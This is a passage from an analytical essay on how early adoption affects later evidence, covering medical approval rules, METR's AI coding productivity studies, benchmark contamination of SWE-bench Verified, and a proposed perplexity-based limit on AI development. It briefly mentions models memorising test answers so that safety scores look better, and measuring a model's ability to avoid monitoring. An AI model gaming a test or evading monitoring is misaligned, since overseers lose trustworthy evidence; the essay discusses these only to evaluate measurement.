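A more damaging objection to waiting is that the research may never happen. A manufacturer may decide that a trial is not worth its cost, and public funders may have better uses for the money. The rule should therefore multiply the research's net value by the chance that someone funds and completes it. In the example with the small expected gain, a chance of about 15% is enough to justify waiting, but only if the health service approves the treatment on the planned date when no results appear. If it instead keeps waiting indefinitely, all 100,000 patients lose the treatment, and the chance has to be at least 48%. Without a realistic prospect of research, an "only in research" ruling has the same effect as a rejection.

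The remaining argument for adopting now is that doctors and health services have stronger duties to the patients in front of them than to unknown people in the future. The rule counts a QALY equally whoever receives it, but someone who accepts this argument can multiply nb by a weight greater than 1. In the example with the small expected gain, waiting remains better unless a present patient's health counts for more than 6.5 times a future patient's. Few people would probably weight present patients that heavily, but if the expected gain were 0.05, a weight of 1.3 would be enough to favor adopting now.

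Claxton and colleagues point out that NICE already gives no special weight to identifiable patients, since the people who lose when money goes to a new treatment are usually anonymous. Some current patients, particularly those with long-term conditions, will also benefit from the research later. Patients outside the trial still receive standard care, as they would if NICE rejected the treatment.

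That last reply is less convincing when doctors already know that the new treatment is better and are unsure only whether the improvement justifies the price. There is then no clinical equipoise, and doctors knowingly give the control group worse care. Claxton and colleagues suggest that for a body like NICE the relevant uncertainty may be about value for money, but they acknowledge that research ethics committees are used to requiring doubt about which treatment works better. A doctor could reasonably find it hard to ask a patient to accept a worse treatment so that the health service can work out what to pay for the better one. The duty to current patients is a much weaker objection when nobody knows whether the treatment works, as with bone marrow transplants and hydroxychloroquine, because the doctor cannot say which choice would fulfil that duty.

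## AI products: measuring effects once almost everyone uses them

Most AI products reach users without a body like NICE first deciding whether the evidence is good enough. Programmers adopted AI coding tools this way, and by late 2025 use of the tools had undermined one of the few experiments designed to measure how much they help with real work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran the experiment and recorded in unusual detail how it lost its basis for comparison.

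### The early 2025 study

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who contribute to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and offer to improve. On average they had worked on their projects for five years. The study ran from February to June 2025 and randomised tasks instead of people:

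1. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI.
2. The equivalent of a coin toss decided whether AI was allowed on each task. If it was, the developer could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in.
3. The developer did the work for $150 an hour, usually while recording the screen, and reported the time it took.

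Each developer worked both with and without AI, so differences in skill could not distort the comparison much. The researchers could check the recordings for contamination.

Developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Across 246 tasks of about two hours each, they took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%. Afterwards they still believed AI had cut their time by 20%.

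Becker and colleagues studied only sixteen people, all working on code they knew well, and warn against applying the result to other settings. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* reanalysed the data, allowing for variation between trials, and put the probability of a true slowdown at only 66% to 79%. A much larger randomised trial, of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another big company, found an average productivity gain of 26%, according to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026). Junior developers gained the most, while senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing, so the two trials conflict less than they first appear to.

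### Why the second study became unreliable

METR began a second study in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks.

| | Time taken when AI was allowed | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

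Both later ranges include zero, but the bigger problem was that developers were avoiding work without AI, which distorted the comparison and led METR (2026) to call the data an unreliable signal. During 2025, many developers had started using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out a whole programming task with little supervision. More developers then declined to join a study that would make them do half their work without AI. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them by hand. Some left tasks unfinished when AI was not allowed, and one developer finished none of those tasks.

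One participant admitted to avoiding tasks that would take 20 hours without AI but two hours with it. Suppose a developer has three tasks like that, and seven others that take 10 hours without AI and nine with it. The table compares average times in a trial that randomises many such tasks.

| What the developer does | Average without AI | Average with AI | Measured saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submits and finishes every kind of task | 13 hours | 6.9 hours | 47% |
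| Holds back the three most suited to AI | 10 hours | 9 hours | 10% |
| Submits them, but abandons them if AI is not allowed | 10 hours | 6.9 hours | 31% |

The coin toss is fair in every row, but the trial still misses most of the benefit when developers hold tasks back, because it can only measure submitted tasks. A larger trial would make the 10% estimate more precise but not bring it closer to 47%. METR's analysis adjusted for how long developers expected each task to take, but no adjustment can recover tasks that never entered the study.

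METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the time AI saved. That is a reasonable inference from the missing people and tasks, but other faults could bias the estimates in either direction. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, had trouble saying how long each task took. Some also reported that the quality of the finished work differed with and without AI.

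The real bias was probably smaller than in the example. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6% time saving across the whole sample. The saving was 12% on tasks where the developer had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. TFD estimated a saving of about 20% by assuming that half the data were missing and resembled the most favourable cases that remained. This estimate was deliberately generous, but it could still be too low because the missing tasks may be unlike any that developers submitted.

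Lower pay may also explain the refusals, since METR had cut the rate from $150 an hour to $50. A developer who values her time at $100 an hour and faces 18 extra hours of work because AI is not allowed would come out $900 ahead for those hours at the old rate and $900 behind at the new one. METR's interviews and surveys suggested that higher expectations of AI were the main cause, but METR accepts that the pay cut contributed. Offering the old rate to a random half of the developers would have helped to separate the two effects. If pay was a large part of the problem, early use of AI had made the comparison more expensive but still possible.

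Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, found posts presenting the 18% figure as proof of a productivity boost, although METR had warned when publishing it that the data were only very weak evidence.

### What METR did instead

METR proposed six ways to continue, three of which keep an experimental comparison. Shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, should reduce refusals. Giving everyone the same fixed task stops developers from choosing what to submit. Randomising developers instead of tasks, so that each uses AI for everything or for nothing, would also help with the problem of developers withholding tasks. But it would deter even more of the people who dislike working without AI, and it would be less likely to detect an effect. The other three proposals were to study records of how people use AI, improve questionnaires, and test what AI agents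 can do on their own.

METR has since tried several of these. Early in 2026 it began exploring whether transcripts of coding agents could show how much time the agents save (METR, *February 2026 progress report*, 2026). Between February and April, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median answers to three questions about the value of their work with AI ranged from 1.4 to 2 times its value without AI. Speed can overstate the benefit because people also use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive dashboard that matters little to the project.

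Even the lower figures are doubtful. People in the early 2025 study overestimated the time AI saved them by about 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, who knew this, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey. METR also examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. It could see the finished work of two, and concluded that both were exaggerating.

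METR used the fixed-task idea in a pilot experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours to make a script for training an AI model run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody had to work without AI, which removes the main reason for refusing to take part. But the experiment compares one AI model with another, much as a late vaccine developer has to compare its product with an authorised vaccine, so it cannot show how much either model helps compared with no AI.

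To link such comparisons to unaided work, researchers must measure people working without AI at least once. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes estimating once how long a fixed set of tasks takes without AI, then paying engineers to do the same tasks with each new model. It puts the cost at roughly $10,000 per model for 50 tasks of about an hour each. This is cheap, but any error in the original estimates would carry into the results for every model. Such baselines can rest on few measurements. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) rates AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

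METR's latest evidence on models working alone is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Models did worse where the work called for judgment. The models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

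These results make it much more likely that the tools now save programmers time, but they don't show how much, because people still have to choose the tasks, explain them and check the results. Early use is also only part of the reason the models are getting harder to measure. Long, open-ended tasks are expensive to time and hard to score, whether or not anyone already uses AI for them.

A small METR team also studied a whole company, Claude developer Anthropic, for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team spent 11 weeks studying internal data and staff surveys and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively credited AI with 80% of the current acceleration. The estimate of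 the pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when the team included other companies' models.

The team had to compare the company with its own past because no similar company was working without AI. They were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. Outsiders cannot check much of the rest of the analysis, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic withheld it for commercial secrecy, so its absence is not an effect of early adoption.

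Other researchers have found comparisons that do not depend on volunteers giving up AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows the same developers for 28 months, from before most of them used AI until after their company required it. *AIDev* (2026) cites a study of a temporary regional restriction on access to AI models, during which productivity fell by 6.4%. The keenest users cannot opt out of such a restriction, although some could presumably get around it. But people who have organised their work around AI may lose more productivity when it is suddenly removed than they first gained by adopting it. Experiments that take AI away from experienced users have the same problem.

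### A tool that probably works

The METR case is stronger evidence than most of the medical cases that early use can damage later research. For convalescent plasma, the evidence that patients avoided a trial was one researcher's account, without figures. METR asked its participants directly, and a large minority said they were withholding tasks because they wanted to use AI. METR had also completed a similar study a few months earlier, when fewer developers used agents, although the comparison is imperfect because the two studies paid participants differently.

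But METR lost evidence about a tool that probably works. Its researchers think AI was saving developers more time by early 2026 than a year before. The refusals to give up AI are weak evidence of this, since people rarely refuse to give up something they find useless. The evidence is weak because developers in the first study also believed AI was helping them when it was slowing them down.

There is also no indication that the coding tools of early 2025 kept out something better. Developers moved from AI-assisted editors to agents within months. They could try a new tool in an afternoon, and many could judge whether it finished the job, so the conditions that keep an inferior medical tool in place were mostly absent. The case therefore supports the second step of the claim about early adoption but not the third. The missing evidence is a problem for people who need to know how large the effect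 is, such as managers deciding how many programmers to hire or governments trying to judge how fast AI is speeding up its own development.

### Study participants who use AI

General-purpose chatbots can also contaminate studies that don't test AI. Psychologists, economists and AI developers often pay people online to write text, label data or answer questions, and want to know what a person would produce unaided.

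In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West asked 44 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to summarise medical abstracts. They used the workers' keystrokes and a program trained to recognise AI text to estimate that 33% to 46% had used a language model. The sample was small and chatbots do this task particularly well, so the estimate is weak evidence about online research in general.

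Nobody had told those workers to avoid AI. In a follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that about 30% of workers used it when given no instructions about it. Asking workers not to use it and making it harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut this by about half. If AI has the same effect as the intervention being tested, the dilution formula implies that halving AI use in the control group from 30% to 15% cuts the sample a trial needs by about a third. Simple precautions are therefore worth taking even though many participants will still use AI.

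A later survey suggests that the habit extends beyond summaries. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) found that 34% of participants from a popular research platform admitted to having used AI to help answer open-ended questions. Because this counts people who had ever done so, not the share of answers that AI wrote, it does not show whether use has risen since 2023. The study also found that AI answers were more alike and more positive than human ones, particularly about social groups. Recruiting more participants would not fix this because, as with sepsis records, the data themselves have changed. A researcher studying prejudice could mistake the positive tone of AI answers for a change in public opinion.

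### AI note-taking for doctors

Two American health systems managed to randomise access to a popular AI product while they were introducing it. The product drafts medical notes from spoken conversations between doctors and patients. Demand was high because doctors spend much of the day on notes and often finish them at home.

In a two-month trial published in 2025, researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) randomly assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties to one of two competing AI products for writing notes or to their usual way of writing them. One product reduced the time doctors spent on each note by 9.5% compared with the control group, while the other made no clear difference. Without a control group, both might have looked useful, or a hospital might have assumed that such similar products work equally well.

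Doctors given the products used them in only about three visits out of ten. Most visits in the AI groups therefore took place without the product, which diluted the effect on the treated side of the trial. The measured saving is a fair guide to what a health system gets from buying the product, but not to what a doctor would save by using it for every patient.

The University of Wisconsin's trial, also from 2025, assigned 66 doctors and other practitioners to start using a note-taking product at different times over 24 weeks. Like the SCREEN trial of sepsis alerts, it eventually gave everyone the product. With the product, practitioners reported less burnout and spent about half an hour less a day on documentation. They knew when they had it, so enthusiasm may have improved their answers about burnout, but is less likely to have affected the documentation time, which software recorded.

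Both trials kept their comparison largely because access was still limited. A doctor without an account could not easily get one elsewhere, because patient recordings have to go through approved software. Doctors also lost little by waiting a few months. Neither condition held for METR's programmers, who could already use agents for the rest of their work.

### Waymo and human drivers

Early deployment of Waymo's driverless taxis has left a large comparison group, because people still drive almost all the cars on the road. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), Kusano and colleagues compared crashes involving Waymo's cars up to January 2025 with crash rates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

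Nobody randomised the journeys, and Kusano and his colleagues worked for Waymo, which decides where and in what conditions its cars drive. The researchers adjusted for location and left out freeways, but they could not match every journey for weather, time of day and traffic. Human drivers fail to report many minor crashes, whereas Waymo has to report its own, so the researchers had to estimate how many human crashes were missing. An error in that estimate could change the size of Waymo's advantage, though it would have to be very large to erase a difference of 92%.

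Deaths are harder to assess than injuries. Americans die on the roads at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would be expected to have fewer than one fatal crash in 56.7 million miles. That distance is too short to show whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people, although it is long enough to show that they injure fewer. For rare outcomes like these, wide deployment produces evidence that a small trial could not, as it does for the rare side effects of a drug.

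### How software differs from medicine

METR could allow AI for one task and forbid it for the next, whereas a surgeon cannot undo an operation to see how the patient would have done without it. Software companies can easily switch a feature on for some users and off for others, and can withhold it from a randomly chosen group after launch. The ethical objections that delayed the catheter trials are usually much weaker here, because waiting a month for a coding tool seriously harms few users.

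But low cost has not produced clear answers about coding tools. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of their introduction at Microsoft, notes that some field experiments that randomly assigned AI to developers found a significant increase in completed work, while others found no significant change. A company that withholds its own product from a hold-out group cannot stop those people from using a competitor's.

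Software also changes faster than most trials can be run and published. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold in a year. A trial that takes a year from its first participant to publication would then describe a product that few people still use. METR's first study appeared in July 2025, weeks after it ended, and agents were already replacing the tools it had tested. Drugs do not change during a trial, so even the hydroxychloroquine results that came months too late still applied to the same drug.

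Under the York approach, such rapid change is a good reason to release a coding tool before a long trial is complete. It is a weaker reason to skip the trial, since some findings still apply after the tested version has been replaced. In 2026, for example, METR was still using the finding that developers mistakenly believed AI was saving them time to judge how far to trust its survey.

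## AI safety techniques and early AI rules

A safety technique is a way to make an AI model less likely to do harm, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests. Companies often use these techniques in products with millions of users before anyone knows how well they work. The idea that such early use crowds out better evidence or better techniques rests mostly on analogy with medicine. The main exception is test data, where there is direct evidence of damage.

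### Comparing models with and without a technique

The well-known released models differ in size, training data and much else, but nearly all have had similar safety training, so a comparison of two of them rarely includes a control without it. The later sepsis trials had a similar problem, because usual care already included most of the protocol they were testing.

AI laboratories have a way around this that hospitals lack. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes two stages of training: pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and reinforcement learning, in which it learns to solve problems, write code and behave as a helpful and harmless assistant. A laboratory can put one copy of a pretrained model through the second stage with a safety technique and another copy without it, then give both the same tests. The copies start out identical,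 which is a closer match than randomisation can achieve with patients. METR had to persuade programmers to work without AI, but a laboratory does not have to persuade a model to go without the safety technique. Outsiders can run the same experiment on models that developers release for anyone to download.

The untreated copy may still pick up some habits from earlier safety-trained models, because text on the internet now includes a great deal of their writing. Laboratories also use several techniques at once, so a matched experiment may show only what one technique adds to the others. Both problems weaken the comparison, but probably much less than using released models would.

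Rare failures are harder to study this way. Suppose a model does something seriously harmful once in every 100,000 conversations, and a technique halves that rate. A researcher would need about 4.7 million conversations with the technique and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A laboratory could generate that many automatically, but artificial conversations may leave out the situations that cause trouble with real users. Testing with real users would require releasing a model without the technique, which a company that believes in the technique will be reluctant to do. The Ontario doctors felt the same way about the catheter, but the comparison is only an analogy because it is unknown how often this reluctance has prevented a useful study of AI safety.

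Trials of hydroxychloroquine competed for patients. AI safety research has less of this problem, because a laboratory can copy a model as often as it likes. Researchers and computing power are still limited, and a popular but weak technique could plausibly use up both. There are no figures on this like those for the Covid-19 trials.

### Tests that models have already seen

A test becomes less useful once models have trained on its answers, as happened with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents the test as part of the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking dangerous capabilities. A model's ability to program without supervision counted towards its risk level, so the test mattered for safety as well as marketing.

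Each problem comes from a bug that programmers reported and fixed in one of 12 open-source projects. A model gets the bug's description and the code from before the fix, and writes its own fix. It passes if the new code passes automated tests that the model cannot see. OpenAI assigned three experts to review each of 1,699 problems from an earlier version, and kept 500.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. The first is that many of the checks were unfair. Engineers audited 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some checks required details that the problem never mentioned. One rejected correct solutions unless they included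 a function with a particular name.

The second reason is that models had seen some of the answers. OpenAI used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem. For at least some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or specific details of the problem text. Google's model could reproduce both when given only a problem's identifier.

These faults push scores in opposite directions, as prevented cases and false cases do in the records of a sepsis alert. The audit implies that about 82 of the 500 problems (16%) were flawed. A model that failed all of those and solved everything else would score about 84%, and the best model already scored 80.9%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. Those problems account for 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the best score had gained in the previous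 six months. People using the test to track progress could therefore no longer tell whether a higher score came from better ability or from memorized answers.

The share of flawed problems is uncertain. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that runs the test itself, labels the test "Flawed" but gives an earlier estimate that only 5–10% of the problems contained errors. OpenAI audited problems that o3 found hard, where flaws are likely to be concentrated, but even if every other problem were sound, 16% of the whole test would be flawed. In a separate review for Epoch AI, Brand and Denain say there is a high risk that models have trained on the test.

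The test's wide use only partly explains why its answers leaked into training data. The fixes were public before the test existed, and developers train models on public code, so some answers would have leaked even if the test had stayed obscure. But OpenAI also points out that people used and discussed the test widely, which made it harder for developers to keep the answers out of their training data. The damage did not permanently prevent a replacement, since OpenAI now recommends a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, on which it found fewer and milder signs of memorisation.

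Safety tests could become unreliable in the same way as SWE-bench Verified, which measures skill. Suppose a public test contains 1,000 dangerous requests, and an old technique makes a model refuse 70% of requests it has never seen. If the model has trained on 400 of the test's requests and refuses all of those, it scores 82%. A new technique that makes a model refuse 80% of unseen requests would look slightly worse if that model had not trained on the test. A company that chose by score would keep the weaker technique. Keeping some requests private would prevent this, as long as nobody leaks them.

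### Safety techniques do get replaced

Safety techniques also take up a company's limited capacity to adopt new ones. Each check added before a launch takes time from a limited number of safety staff. Once a check is part of the launch procedure, managers may feel they have dealt with the risk, even if the check achieves little. This is again an argument from analogy, and recent events suggest that AI companies can drop an established technique more easily than hospitals can drop an established practice.

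Anthropic and OpenAI have both changed methods central to their safety work. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution. In January 2026 it replaced the constitution's list of standalone principles with a text that gives the reasons for the behaviour it wants, though it kept firm rules for some high-stakes cases (*Claude's new constitution*). In November 2026 OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had introduced safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

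They could do so partly because they controlled both the old method and the new one. No insurer paid them extra to keep the old one, whereas Medicare paid clinics extra to use mammography software. But these examples are weak evidence of how often weak techniques survive, because there is no announcement when nobody reconsiders a technique. A replacement may also be no improvement. Anthropic's new constitution could work worse than the old one, and only a comparison of models trained on each would show whether it does.

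Shared standards are harder to change than one company's procedures, because several competitors have to agree.

### A speed limit based on perplexity

In late November 2026, OpenAI proposed a shared standard for slowing AI development. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should compare their models by a measure called perplexity. He suggested limits that developers would promise not to cross until they could better understand and monitor AI. On 30 November, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, with proof of adequate safeguards before each step up. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a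 company that broke the rules, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

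A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Researchers often use the logarithm of this number, called the loss. Lower is better for both.

Limiting perplexity has real advantages. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has remained a useful guide to progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Pachocki also regards better prediction as the main source of surprising new abilities. If that is right, such a limit could hold back dangerous abilities that nobody has thought to test for.

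One practical problem is that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give the next word a probability of 1/16. If the first company splits the word into two tokens with a probability of 1/4 each, its model has a perplexity of 4. If the second splits it into four tokens with a probability of 1/2 each, its model has a perplexity of 2 and looks much closer to the limit. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Davidmanheim (2026) raises this objection in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. A neutral body could fix the problem by measuring every model on the same text and averaging over characters instead of tokens.

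Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with objections that are harder to fix. The most important is that loss measures only pretraining, so it misses what a model gains from reinforcement learning. The table in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* shows OpenAI models, with figures from Faisal (2026). The capability scores come from Anthropic's own version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

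| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Similarly, three successive versions of Claude scored 130, 133 and 140 at nearly the same loss.

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could cheat. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the deliberately silly example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Such a model has infinite perplexity, because it gives some real text a probability of zero, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but subtler ones might be hard to tell from honest changes in training.

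The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. A shift towards riskier training would be a direct harm of the limit, separate from any crowding out.

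The effect of a perplexity limit can be partly measured. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did among the best of these models overall (plausible range 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, a year's progress would take about 23 months under a limit. Ivanov is unsure that it would, particularly because companies would put more effort into everything the limit didn't cover. Even so, perplexity limits look partly effective.

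Larsen and colleagues argue that missing some kinds of progress makes such a partial measure incomplete but not harmful, unless it displaces something stronger. They think the benefit of having any real standard most likely outweighs that risk, because companies could add further limits later, but they have no data to support this judgement. A common standard becomes more useful with each company that joins, so the first standard could gain the kind of head start that Arthur's model describes. But companies that have never agreed on any limit may find the first agreement much harder than the second.

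Larsen and colleagues are more worried about what happens when a limit ends. Companies could keep discovering better training methods that the limit stops them from using, then catch up quickly once it is relaxed. Lorica makes a similar point. Larsen and colleagues think this would make the limit harmful only if the faster progress later outweighed the time gained.

The two companies disagree less than some headlines suggested. Pachocki had proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Kaplan called his article valuable and published Anthropic's own loss figures in return. Kaplan would also measure a model's capability after all its training, its ability to avoid monitoring and its contribution to AI research, and have outside auditors work inside the companies to check these measurements. Nobody had yet adopted the proposed measure, so the claim about early adoption does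 not apply. Critics had the chance to test the proposal against OpenAI's own published figures within two weeks, before any company depended on it, a chance doctors never had with the pulmonary artery catheter.

### Laws built on the same assumption

Some early AI laws were already based on the assumption that Kaplan criticises. Caputo (2025) pointed out in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were largely relying on the idea that bigger pretraining runs produce more capable models, while companies were turning to other methods.

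California's 2025 law on advanced AI shows the difficulty of writing early AI rules. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. According to Faisal, Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer. If the law counts operations as Anthropic does, most of those models fall below its threshold, although outsiders had assumed they were far above it. The European Union's threshold for its strictest duties is ten times lower, so those duties may still apply to them.

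Legislators can lower a threshold, and the California law requires a state department to recommend updates to its definitions every year. But changing a threshold in a law takes a political majority, whereas OpenAI could drop SWE-bench Verified on its own.

### Do mild measures reduce support for strong ones?

A weak rule might also block a better one by making people feel that the problem is being handled. The best evidence on this comes from experiments on environmental policy.

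Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019), in *Nudging out support for a carbon tax*, tested a nudge, a change in how choices are presented that leaves people free to decide. The nudge enrolled households in a renewable electricity plan unless they opted out. Across six experiments, including one with people involved in making policy, participants were less likely to support a carbon tax when the nudge was also on offer. The researchers attribute this to the nudge giving people false hope of solving the problem at little cost. When they told participants how small its effect would be, support for the tax no longer fell, and people still supported the nudge.

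In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2019) describe experiments with three groups that press for environmental rules: voters, activists and government officials. In all three, learning that companies had adopted a modest voluntary programme reduced the desire for stricter government regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

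Later work is less discouraging. Sparkman, Attari and Weber (2021), in *Moderating spillover*, found that asking people to focus on their own sustainable behaviour rarely reduced their support for climate policy and sometimes increased it. This is evidence against a general rule that small steps satisfy people, though it does not directly contradict the earlier results, because changing one's own habits differs from a government nudge or an industry programme. A mild measure seems most likely to displace stronger ones when people believe it will largely solve the problem.

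All these experiments measured what people said they supported, usually just after they read a description. None followed a real law to see whether it failed. Opinion may recover after a few weeks, and a small change in opinion may not alter any vote.

A mild measure can be worth adopting even if it makes a stricter one less likely to pass. Suppose a mild rule would prevent 5% of some harm and a strict one would prevent a further 50%. The mild rule does more good than harm unless it lowers the strict rule's chance of passing by more than 10 percentage points (5 / 50). If the mild rule prevents only 1%, a drop of more than 2 points makes it harmful. The risk is therefore greatest with measures that look substantial but prevent almost no harm.

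### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

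The accord resembles the programmes that Malhotra and colleagues studied, since it is voluntary and covers several of the largest American developers. Their evidence suggests that it could reduce pressure for a binding law. But the comparison is loose, because the government took part in the accord and some people may see it as the beginning of regulation instead of a substitute for it. The public may also worry more about AI than the experiments' participants did about pollution. Nobody appears to have tested how hearing about the accord affects support for legislation, though a survey experiment could do so cheaply.

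The order of the deadlines creates a more specific risk. Companies have to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. If the first contracts settle what auditors may see, and the standards then follow existing practice, a weak form of audit could become the norm. But a month or two of experience could also help officials write better standards. Which happens probably depends on how easy the contracts are to change.

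It is also too early to call the accord weak, because an auditor with access to internal records could supply evidence that outsiders lack. METR's assessment of Anthropic shows the value and limits of such access, since Anthropic withheld much of the most informative evidence from publication. If auditors report only to the company that pays them, the accord will reassure people without producing much public evidence. Hagmann and colleagues found displacement under that condition.

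### Acting before the evidence arrives

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by some 30 countries, calls the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma": AI changes quickly, while evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Governments may adopt ineffective or harmful measures if they act early, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks.

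*Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani et al., 2025) argues that evidence should guide AI rules and that those rules should help produce evidence faster. It recommends encouraging companies to test models before release, requiring them to disclose more about their safety practices, monitoring harms after release, and protecting independent researchers who look for faults.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) are more suspicious of the demand for evidence. They argue that a very high standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect some risks, and point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They think the first aim of AI regulation should be to help people identify and study risks, and they list 15 regulatory goals that would serve this aim.

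Casper and colleagues' better argument is that AI companies hold much of the relevant evidence. Governments that wait for proof before requiring disclosure are waiting for information that companies have little reason to release. Doctors could run an independent trial of a catheter, but outsiders cannot retrain a company's private model with its safety techniques left out. The argument from tobacco is weaker because that history does not show that every call for evidence is a delaying tactic.

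Both papers favour early rules that generate information. The York approval rule supports such rules, because its main reason for waiting is that approval may stop research, and a duty to publish test results makes research easier. Objections to that duty therefore have to rest on other drawbacks, such as the staff time it takes and the exposure of commercial secrets. The disagreement is about rules that restrict what companies may build or release. Casper and colleagues would accept weaker evidence for these rules when the possible harm is severe, and critics can reasonably reply that a mistaken restriction delays useful products and may be hard to repeal.

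Rules meant to gather evidence can also fail like other early interventions. If a law requires companies to report scores on a named public test, it may keep that test in use after models have learned the answers. A reporting requirement that starts at 10²⁶ training operations provides no information about models trained with fewer, however capable they are.

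## Ways to deploy early and still learn

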